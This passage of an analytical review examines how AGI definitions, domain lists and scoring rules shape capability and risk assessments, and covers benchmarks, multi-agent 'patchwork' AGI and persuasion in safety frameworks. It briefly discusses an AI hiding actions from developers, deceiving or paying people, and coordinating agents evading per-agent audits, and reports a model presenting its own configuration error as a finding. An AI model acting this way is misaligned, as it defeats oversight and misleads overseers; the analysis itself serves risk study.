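Each list described so far depends on a judgment about what matters: the abilities psychologists test, the work employers pay for, the harms that kill many people, or the skills that bring power. Some critics, many of them AI researchers, argue that evidence about AI systems cannot show which of these is the right basis. In their view, anyone who draws up a list makes a political and ethical decision, often while presenting it as a technical one.

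### A taxonomy of choices

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that "intelligent" is what philosophers call a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone healthy, for example, describes their body and also approves of its condition. Likewise, a test designer who decides which behaviour earns points is also deciding what is worth being good at. Definitions of AGI raise the further question of what kinds of machine are worth building.

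They then sort existing definitions by the choices behind them.

| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which value counts | Economic value (OpenAI's charter) | A wider set of human values (*Levels of AGI*) |
| Physical tasks | Required (Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in an average American home) | Left out (*Levels of AGI*) |
| Process or outcome | The system must have a mind (John Searle) | Only results matter (*Levels of AGI*) |
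| Generality | Essential (Goertzel) | Not required (Bostrom's 2014 book) |
| Individual or group | One system, tested alone (François Chollet) | Collectives too (Bostrom's 2014 book) |
| Goals | Skill at reaching given goals (Legg and Hutter) | Also judging which goals are worth pursuing |
| Measurability | Leave out what nobody can measure (*Levels of AGI*) | Keep it in (Bostrom's 2014 book) |
| Most important tasks | Language (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Logic and arithmetic (Gary Marcus) |
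| A general factor, *g* | Look for one in machines (Hernández-Orallo and colleagues) | Do without one (most others) |

Some of these choices directly determine the domain list. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in 2023 that AI had achieved the most important parts of AGI, they acknowledged that language models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. Their verdict therefore implied that these weaknesses mattered less than strengths such as translation, which no experiment could have shown.

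Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object to such judgments only when researchers leave them unstated. *Levels of AGI*, for example, offers a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but the best list for one of these purposes may not be the best for another. Anyone choosing a list for assessing risk first has to decide which risks matter most, such as human extinction or the harms AI already causes. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this problem with their separate definitions of dangerous AI.

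### The illusion of consensus

A follow-up paper, *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. The first is the "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same term and wrongly assume that they share a goal. Two researchers may both say they are working towards AGI when one wants to automate office work and the other wants a machine that learns like a child. Because they use the same word, neither has to defend their choice of goal.

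Several of the other traps also concern the domain list. Researchers may present a goal as purely technical when it depends on social values. They may adopt a goal because of money or luck, as when they chase the top score on a popular benchmark. They may also put off deciding what a system is for by promising that it will be general, which the paper calls "generality debt". *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) makes a related criticism, arguing that researchers treat success on a fixed set of benchmark tasks as a measure of a stable underlying trait, despite evidence to the contrary.

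Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals instead of one, and involve more disciplines and affected communities in choosing them. They reject the alternative of keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better, though they concede that this might avoid some of the traps. One reason is that people value AGI as a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the term is so loaded that a careful definition would not stop people from projecting hopes and fears onto it.

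### Who benefits from a definition

Hanna and Bender (2025) write in *The Myth of AGI* that definitions of AGI vary in ways that "primarily suit the economic arrangements" of those trying to build it, or the mystique of fringe ideologies. Their examples include OpenAI's charter, a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI by $100 billion in profit, and Mark Zuckerberg's remark that he has no one-sentence definition. They argue that the vague promise of AGI helps companies attract private and public money and has helped justify limits on AI regulation. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) likewise calls vendors' definitions "political instruments", and adds that their framing affects what observers measure and which problems a company can put off.

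The accusation is a good reason to check who wrote a definition, but a company's financial interest does not make its definition wrong. Financial interest can also favor opposite claims, since a company raising money may want to say that AGI is close or already here, while one facing regulation may want to say that it is far off. The accusation is perhaps more worrying when applied to lists of harms, because a company can avoid testing and safeguards for a domain by leaving it out.

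### Why a verdict depends on the mix of tasks

One way to avoid choosing domains would be to count every possible task. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried something close to this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines an agent's intelligence as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(e)) · V(π, e).

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over every environment e that a computer could simulate, V is the agent's expected reward in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments count for more. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1/1,000,000.

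Even a list of every domain needs weights, and somebody has to choose them. Legg and Hutter's measure weights environments by program length, which depends on the language the program is written in (formally, on a "reference machine"). They maintain that the measure does not depend on any subjective criteria, but they concede that a different reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that, for any single environment, one can choose a reference machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on how it does there.

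Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the dependence explicit. In his framework, a system is an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution (how often each task comes up), a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as computing power. The first of his nine conditions is breadth:

P(score ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of tasks the system may fail.

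Suppose an AI office assistant scores 95 out of 100 at drafting documents and 10 at recalling what a client said last week. The condition is that it must score at least 80 on at least 95 percent of its tasks. If 97 percent of the tasks are drafting and 3 percent are recall, it meets the condition. If the mix changes to 94 percent drafting and 6 percent recall, the same system no longer meets it.

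To prove the general result, Majumdar replaces a share η of the original mix with a task the system fails. If it failed a share f before, it now fails

(1 − η)f + η,

and the verdict changes once this exceeds δ. In the example, f is 3 percent, so an η of just over 2 percent is enough. If the assistant had failed nothing in the original mix, η would have to exceed 5 percent. Majumdar writes that "arbitrarily small" changes can overturn a verdict, but his proof covers only changes larger than δ. A system that passes comfortably will still pass after a small enough change.

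The result also assumes that the family of tasks contains at least one that the system fails, that evaluators accept a mix that includes more of it, and that the verdict is a simple pass or fail. A profile of separate scores, such as 95 for drafting and 10 for recall, stays the same whatever the mix, which is a reason to publish profiles, as Burnell and colleagues propose.

If the assistant instead needed only an average score of 80, it would pass as long as recall made up less than about 18 percent of its tasks. Majumdar proves that requiring a high average under every possible mix of tasks amounts to judging a system by its worst task. He rejects that standard because adding a single task chosen to make the system fail could then determine the result.

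The same is true outside AI. A learner driver who cannot parallel park may pass or fail depending on how often examiners ask for it. The theorem shows that a verdict can depend on the mix, but not that any particular verdict would change under a different one. For example, GPT-5 fell short of full marks in eight of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, so it would miss their 100 percent standard under any weighting that counted at least one of those eight.

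### Disagreement near the border

AI Snake Oil's essay *AGI is not a milestone* suggests that if AGI were a momentous milestone, it should be obvious when someone has built it. The essay argues that a company's declaration of AGI, under any definition, would give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disputes the charge that disagreement about what "AGI" means makes the term empty. He compares approaching AGI to driving towards a region with vague borders. From far away, the borders hardly matter, because the region lies in the same direction wherever they are drawn. Close up, the passengers start to argue about whether they have arrived. Growing disagreement may therefore be a sign that AGI is near.

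Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, uses a similar picture in a 2026 essay but draws the opposite conclusion. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She argues that the term was useful when AI was far from all of them, but now misleads people because today's best systems satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others. She would replace it with specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

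Irving's comparison is a good answer to the claim that disagreement over definitions means nothing important is happening. It is weaker as evidence that AGI is near, because people also disagreed when it was far away. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites a survey from about two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The comparison also assumes that AI will meet the various definitions at about the same time. A system with a jagged profile might do most paid work years before it can learn as a person does, or the other way round. Toner's advice is safer in that case, since it does not assume that AI will reach the milestones all at once.

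### Grading the definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* accepts that no definition is free of values, but argues that some are better than others for settling a public dispute. It grades each definition high, partial or low on five criteria and does not combine the grades. The definition in OpenAI's charter gets "partial" on all five.

| Criterion | Question | Why the charter gets only "partial" |
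|---|---|---|
| Operationalizability | Could independent evaluators turn it into a test and agree on the result? | Measurable in principle, but unclear on which occupations count and whether AI must actually replace workers |
| Generality | Does it require breadth across domains fixed in advance? | "Most" work is broad, but whoever applies the definition selects the occupations |
| Autonomy | Does it state whether the system must act on its own? | It requires autonomy but gives no condition anyone could check |
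| Reference standard | What must the system match or beat? | Human workers, with no detail on their skill, cost or quality of work |
| Stability | Will the rule mean the same thing later? | No record governs how the set of occupations should change over time |

A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who can change the rule. According to the audit, a company with a stake in the verdict wrote the charter's definition, nobody has the job of certifying AGI, and there is no outside check. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues scores better on the criteria, and is rated "high" for operationalizability, generality and reference standard.

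The framework is most useful for finding where an argument switches definitions. Its test case is the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. "Many tasks" is an easy test, and the person making the claim can pick the tasks. "A well-educated adult" makes the claim sound more impressive because it suggests the much harder standard that Hendrycks and colleagues set, which requires matching such a person across the whole range of abilities. Outperforming that person on many tasks meets only the easier standard.

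One person chose the definitions, the criteria and the grades, and nobody has yet tested whether other evaluators would agree. The criteria also suit public verdicts better than early warnings. The paper acknowledges that a definition meant to trigger protective action could reasonably allow more false alarms.

### Which risk claims need a list

Many risk claims do not use the term AGI. OpenAI's decision to test Astra for hacking reflected a judgment about which harms matter, but that judgment did not determine the reported result, that Astra could break into a well-defended operating system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the same exception for research on deception, on keeping AI systems correctable and on thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, none of which requires deciding what counts as AGI.

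This view poses a bigger problem for claims such as "AGI will arrive by 2035 and may kill everyone." Majumdar calls such a forecast a category error if it names no distribution of tasks. The speaker can usually fix it by naming the list. Someone who fears AI that can run power stations and chip factories without people, for example, should make the forecast about that ability. Some arguments will fail once the list is named, because their evidence concerns one list and their conclusion another, as when someone cites a high score on office tasks to show that a system could seize power.

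The formal result is also a reason to be more cautious about safety claims. A developer may find that a model behaves well on 99.999 percent of ordinary requests, but an attacker can send only the kind on which it fails, so the risk of misuse depends on the mix of requests the attacker chooses. Majumdar concludes that any safety guarantee must state the tasks it covers.

The critique implies that many claims about risk should come with the list of domains they rely on, but it does not refute such claims in general. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would say that naming the list is not enough. They cite research by Ahmad Elabbar on the UN's climate reports, where 89 percent of government reviews of the summaries for policymakers come from developed nations. Elabbar argues that openness about value judgments does little for people who lack the expertise to work out the alternatives. Blili-Hamelin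 and colleagues therefore want the people AI affects to help decide what AI should be, through elected representatives or citizens' assemblies, with experts still involved. This is a reasonable way to decide which harms belong on a list, but it is less suited to judging whether a particular model has crossed a threshold, which takes technical evidence and sometimes has to happen within days.

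## Whether weakness in one domain limits the danger from the rest

The choice of domains would matter much less if AI abilities rose and fell together. A system that was excellent at mathematics and programming would then be good at nearly everything else, so leaving memory or persuasion off the list would hardly change the assessment. If a system can be strong in some domains and weak in others, the list can determine the assessment. People who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about whether a weakness makes it less dangerous. One person may cite a model's poor memory as a reason not to fear it yet, while another replies that the attack they have in mind takes an hour, or that the attacker can take notes.

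### One set of scores, many totals

GPT-5's ability scores from 2025 show how much depends on the list. The marks that Hendrycks and colleagues gave it ran from 10 out of 10 for mathematics to 0 for long-term memory storage, and averaged 57 percent. Other lists and other aggregation rules give very different results from the same scores:

| List and rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten abilities, averaged | 27% | 57% |
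| Only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning | 45% | 90% |
| Without memory storage and speed | 30% | 67.5% |
| With an eleventh ability, on which the model scores 0 | 24.5% | 51.8% |
| With an eleventh ability, on which the model scores 10 | 33.6% | 60.9% |
| Geometric mean of all ten | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 0% |

(The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so a single zero makes it zero.)

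The 90 percent comes from the abilities that written exams mostly test, so anyone who judged GPT-5 by exams alone would have thought it close to the standard of a well-educated adult.

If persuasion were added to the list with the same weight as the other domains, a brilliant persuader and a hopeless one with otherwise equal scores would differ by only nine points in total. The total would therefore still be a very poor measure of the risk of manipulation.

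GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no choice or weighting of those ten could put GPT-4 ahead. But most risk claims are about whether a system has reached some level, and the measured level can vary from 0 to 90 percent depending on which abilities the definition includes.

### A score that penalises gaps

An average lets strength in one domain pay for weakness in another. This fits awkwardly with a comparison that Hendrycks and colleagues make themselves, between a mind and a high-performance engine whose weakest parts limit its power. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, takes the engine seriously and proposes a stricter way to combine the same ten scores. It uses a family of averages,

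M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p),

where each s is a score between 0 and 1, n is the number of abilities, and p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores dominate. As p falls further, M gets closer and closer to the lowest score.

No single value of p is obviously right, so Fourati averages over a range of them:

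C = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, with p running from −1 to 1.

The resulting coherence score is 24 percent for GPT-5 and 7 percent for GPT-4. GPT-5 gets 58 percent at p = 1 (a point above the published total), 50 percent at p = 0.5, 16 percent at p = 0 (the geometric mean), and roughly zero at p = −0.5 and p = −1. The geometric mean is above zero because Fourati replaces every zero with 0.000001 to keep the calculation from collapsing.

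Most of the fall from 57 to 24 percent comes from GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage. Fourati imagines a later model that scores 3 out of 10 for memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. Its ordinary average would be 60 percent, only three points higher, but the formula gives it a coherence score of about 54 percent. Removing memory storage from the list has a similar effect, raising the average to 63 percent and the coherence score to about 58 percent. Penalizing gaps therefore makes the score depend far more on the choice of domains, especially on whether the weakest one is included.

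The coherence score also depends on how zeros are treated. If Fourati had replaced them with 0.01, or 1 percent of full marks, GPT-5's score would have been about 36 percent. Nobody can say which replacement is correct, because a score of zero does not show how badly the model failed the test.

Fourati argues that GPT-5's stricter coherence score of 24 percent is more realistic than 58 percent, noting that it is closer to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning benchmark on which two versions scored about 18 and 10 percent. This is weak evidence. A benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its questions are, and ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, whereas GPT-5's coherence score is low mainly because of its poor memory.

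The objection to averaging is still a good one, and it also applies within each ability. GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning combines full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind, half marks for induction, and zero for adaptation (working out an unstated rule from feedback). The weighted geometric mean of those parts, again with a tiny number in place of the zero, is 19 percent.

The right way to combine domain scores depends on how the danger works. An average is reasonable for an employer who wants to hand many separate jobs to AI and can leave the ones it does badly to people. For an attack that takes one skill, the highest relevant score matters, and AI companies' lists of dangerous capabilities work this way. The lowest score is appropriate for a long plan that fails if any necessary ability is missing. On GPT-5's profile, the average is 57 percent, the highest score is 100 percent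 and the lowest is 0. Even the lowest-score rule needs a list of abilities drawn up for the particular danger, because slow reactions would not stop most harmful plans.

### Why correlated scores do not mean balanced abilities

Much of the case for treating capability as one thing comes from studies that compare many models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two from 2024, one by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac and the other by Ren and colleagues. They found that many AI abilities correlate strongly with the computing power used in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Krakauer's newer analysis also found a strong general factor, although it explained less of the variation among the few recent reasoning models he examined.

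These results concern differences between models, so they do not show that any one model is good at everything. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 in mathematics and 10, 20 and 30 in memory. The correlation between the two abilities is perfect, yet every model scores 60 points lower in memory than in mathematics. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each test's average first, so the result does not reflect how badly all the models do on one of the tests.

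A study of correlations between test scores can't include an ability that every model lacks. If every model scored zero for memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the scores would not vary, so their correlation with other scores would be undefined and the researchers would have to leave that test out. The study could then report a strong general factor even if none of the models could form lasting memories.

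A shared cause is enough to produce the correlation between abilities in different domains. Training a larger model on more data usually improves performance in many domains at once, much as a richer school tends to get better results in both French and physics. That doesn't mean the pupils' French helps them with physics, or that they are equally good at both.

Correlations between abilities are still useful for warnings. If abilities have usually risen together, a jump in a model's general scores is a reason to retest its hacking and biology skills before any specific sign of danger appears. OpenAI's rule of monitoring every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol relies on such a link. Treating a low overall score as reassurance is riskier, because even when abilities are correlated, a model can be much better in a dangerous domain than its overall score suggests.

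### Where abilities come apart

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, merges results from many benchmarks into one scale in a direct attempt to measure capability as one thing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied that score.

Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work, in five categories that include graphic design and planning research projects. Graders apply the standards they would use for an employee. Hong and colleagues explain that a score of 100 percent would mean Epoch could safely hand the task to AI, while 65 percent means the result met 65 percent of the requirements. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 tie on the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged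 65 percent on this test, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Neither model met the employee standard on any task.

The gap is good evidence that two models can match on a broad index but differ in what they can do for an employer. But it comes from a single research organisation, and a month earlier, in October, the older Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had tied at 65 percent on Epoch's work. The test also gets harder as models improve, because Epoch removes tasks that AI can already do. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

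Some of the failures were in judgment, which benchmarks with clear right answers seldom test. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A model that makes such mistakes would need supervision in research, but it might still be very good at finding flaws in software, where a failed attack is obvious.

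Splitting the index by subject can also reverse the ranking. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall before Fable 5.2 came out. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

Rankings of the newest models also differ between benchmarks that cover different domains. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra behind Fable 5.2 overall but ahead of it in building 3D scenes and in robotics. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they found it bad at software engineering. They think choosing domains by their share of GDP, as GDPval does, is a mistake. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers 11 fields in which they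 expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology and the improvement of AI itself, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. The benchmarks also use different tasks, so the choice of domains may not fully explain the different rankings.

These reversals happen among models with similar overall scores. A lead of two or three points can disappear when one subject gets more weight, but GPT-5 beat GPT-4 on almost any list of domains. For risk, the large gaps between a single model's abilities in different domains matter more.

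Vision is the best-documented weakness of this sort. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text. Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly because a failure on them would be surprising, so errors are probably more common in the test than in everyday use. The visual share also depends on how many of the questions involve pictures.

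Other tests of vision have had similar results. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that models were consistently weak on 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can answer. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 wrong answers that 24 models gave to puzzles about pictures. Misperceiving what was in plain view caused 53 percent of the failures, missing something the picture only implied caused 41 percent, and errors in abstract reasoning caused only 5 percent.

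Unreliability limits a danger less when the system can try again. A model that answers correctly 97 percent of the time, with each try independent, will get four in a row right only 88.5 percent of the time, so repetition alone explains most of the drop that Kelly and colleagues measured. But the best five models always got at least one answer right in four tries. A criminal who asks for code and can check whether it runs needs only one success. An AI system hiding its actions from its developers may need to avoid every mistake, because one slip could expose it. The same error rate therefore offers much more protection against such a system than against the criminal.

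### Filling a gap with tools or people

A weakness limits a danger only if the dangerous task needs the missing ability and nothing outside the model can supply it. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system that cannot plan will struggle with long, many-step tasks, and that one with poor social understanding will do badly in complicated dealings with people. Both predictions assume that the system works alone.

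Tools can close some gaps almost entirely. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 percent on a benchmark of abstract puzzles with the standard software that the benchmark's organisers use for every model, and 99.9 percent with an adapter for its provider's own system. Someone who had seen only the lower score might have concluded that Astra had a serious weakness in solving unfamiliar problems. The higher score is a better guide to what a determined user could do, provided that the user can get the same setup.

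Other weaknesses persist even when models have good tools. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answered questions about 161 scientific images and could run code and inspect the images closely. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, got 64 percent of the questions right on all three attempts. More tool use did not reliably raise scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60 percent to Sol's 59.

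Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about web search. A model that invents facts can look them up instead, but this makes up for only part of what is wrong with its memory. Search cannot return what the model learned from a private conversation last week unless somebody stored the conversation and gave the model access to it. A model that helps with a single crime may need only a published fact, which search can find, while one that pursues its own plan for months would need a record of its earlier conversations.

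People can supply abilities that tools cannot, often with little effort. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes a month of his time. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment salespeople about coming park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, said he would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had given him the plan. He stopped before launching the business. He doubted that the model could run it alone, but suspected that it could with a few hours of human work a week.

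That is an informed guess about a business that never opened. A second experiment shows more clearly what the human contributed. Mollick had Fable 5.2 turn a notoriously hard literature course from 1941 into a website. The first version was accurate but dull, and the next was a children's game. The model fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but had not identified any of them on its own. If that pattern is common, a small amount of human judgment can enable a great deal of AI work.

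Help of this kind matters most for misuse. A criminal gang or a government already has people who can check results, remember last week's progress and do physical tasks. These people can fill a gap in the AI's abilities, so the gap protects the public only if their labour is expensive or the necessary skill is rare. An AI acting against its developers would have more trouble getting help, because it would have to pay people, deceive them or find some who shared its aims. Any weakness in dealing with people would therefore make its other gaps harder to fill.

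### Generality spread across many agents

An AI system could also get help from other AI systems. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) defines AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do. The paper argues that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a group of AI agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills and access to different tools.

The argument rests on comparisons with companies and financial markets. A company can design, build and sell an aircraft although no employee could do all three, because it divides the work and combines the results. AI agents could form similar groups, up to fully automated firms. In a financial market, nobody needs to assign the work. Traders act on their own information and incentives, prices combine that information, and the market can do things that no single trader can. Agents that trade services with one another might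 also become generally capable as a group without anyone planning it.

In a hypothetical example, three agents are scored in ten domains. Each agent scores 90 in four domains and 10 in the other six, and every domain has at least one agent that scores 90. Each agent averages 42, with a lowest score of 10. If the group could always pass a task to the right agent, it would score 90 in every domain, but an evaluator who tested the agents one at a time would report three narrow systems.

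*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) applies the idea to safety checks. Every agent might pass its own alignment audit while the group had abilities that none of the audits covered. Good behaviour by each agent would not guarantee good behaviour by the group once the agents coordinated and delegated tasks to one another. For example, one agent might collect information about a company's staff, another write emails and a third test passwords, each for a reason that looked harmless by itself.

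The calculation with three agents gives an upper limit, because a real group loses something whenever it passes work on. If each handover succeeds 95 percent of the time and mistakes can't be corrected, a project that needs 20 handovers succeeds only 36 percent of the time. Some tasks are also hard to divide, such as a negotiation that may need persuasion, memory and quick judgment within the same few seconds.

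The agents must also have different weaknesses. GPT-4 was not better than GPT-5 at anything on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, so the two would gain nothing by working together and would still score zero for memory storage. Shared weaknesses seem to be common in vision. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* found that when at least five models failed a puzzle, typically 80 percent of the failures had the same cause. A group of only such models would probably misread many of the same pictures, however large it was.

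Memory is easier for a group to supply. Companies keep files so that they don't have to rely on what their employees remember, and AI agents can keep a shared record that each new agent reads before it starts work. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a workaround and expect it to fail as details accumulate over weeks. But when the work is divided, each agent needs less of that detail. An agent that only tests passwords does not need the whole history of the project. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage was therefore a better reason to doubt that it could replace an employee on its own than to doubt what a well-organised group of agents could do.

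## Whether persuasion belongs on the list

AI companies have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs on a list of dangerous capabilities. The case for including it is that an AI system that could talk people into helping it could get around many of its other weaknesses, because people can supply money, passwords and physical labour. OpenAI listed persuasion, dropped it and then partly restored it under another name. Experiments in 2026 found that AI can beat expert human persuaders in text conversations, but that most of the effect is gone ten months later.

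### How the companies have classified it

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons of mass destruction and models' ability to act on their own. It rated a model by the kind of human persuasion it could reproduce at almost no cost. A Low model was about as persuasive as a poor-quality article, and a Medium one matched a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a typical person. A High model matched a "country-wide change agent", a phrase OpenAI did not define. A Critical model could "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief that went against their natural interest, which OpenAI called "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Under the framework, OpenAI could not release a model that remained High after safeguards, or continue developing one that remained Critical.

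In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and did not make it a Research Category. OpenAI said that the framework covered only severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it did not specify which of its five criteria they failed. It argued that many of the problems needed solutions across society. OpenAI said it would rely on banning the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigating misuse, and working towards standards that show where online content comes from. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would stop assessing models for persuasion risk before release.

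Some skills related to persuasion stayed on the list. The 2023 version had put tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) under persuasion. Version 2 places social engineering in the Research Category for long sequences of independent action, and deception in the Research Category for undermining safeguards. OpenAI was therefore still studying whether a model could trick an employee as part of a cyberattack, but its framework no longer covered a model that could change a country's political views.

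Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite. Flynn and colleagues announced a new threshold for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", where severe harm could reasonably result. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had developed new tests to track the capability.

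Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still describes its manipulation threshold as exploratory. It recommends the same security against theft for a highly manipulative model as for one that gives serious help with cyberattacks or weapons. Google argues against costlier protection because manipulation would do harm more slowly and society could defend itself. Google tests for signs that a model is approaching the threshold, but its Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for less extreme harm, do not cover manipulation. Google shares OpenAI's view that society can provide some of the defence, but used it to decide how strict the safeguards should be rather than, as OpenAI did, to argue for removing persuasion from the list.

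OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers harmful manipulation, which it defines as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations and election interference. It also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework requires thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses.

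The document's chapter on risk tiers defines three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Harmful manipulation has a heading in that chapter but no tiers, so a model could not reach a higher tier for it, however persuasive the model proved to be. OpenAI writes only that its approach "remains exploratory due to its nascency as a systemic risk area", and that monitoring after release may address the risks better than testing beforehand. It estimates the likelihood and severity of harm in the other three domains, but is still developing a way to assess manipulation.

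When it announced the document, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, and that the new document applies relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. Manipulation does not fit this description, because version 2 of the framework has no section on persuasion to apply. OpenAI now covers the domain when it explains how it complies with the law, but has not restored it to the list of domains that can delay a release under the company's own rules. That could change, because OpenAI is rewriting the framework and, as Constantin reported in August 2026, plans to involve outside organisations.

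### Contests with expert persuaders

Earlier studies had found AI about as persuasive as ordinary people recruited online, or somewhat more so. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against experts in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

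| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had a larger estimated effect than the AI. Among participants who had opposed the proposal at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with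 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI seems to have won mainly by volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the experimental groups, this number closely predicted how far opinions moved. Accuracy mattered less, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

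These results make it harder to place persuasion on a list of mental abilities. Burnell and colleagues put it under social cognition. But the AI's lead depended more on fast writing and wide knowledge than on special insight into people, so a system could win these contests and still be a poor negotiator.

How much an AI's victory means also depends on which humans it beat. In one part of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), participants either talked with a chatbot or watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate. Beating a short video is easier than beating a champion debater who can reply to participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than their debaters, and that their persuaders were strangers to the participants.

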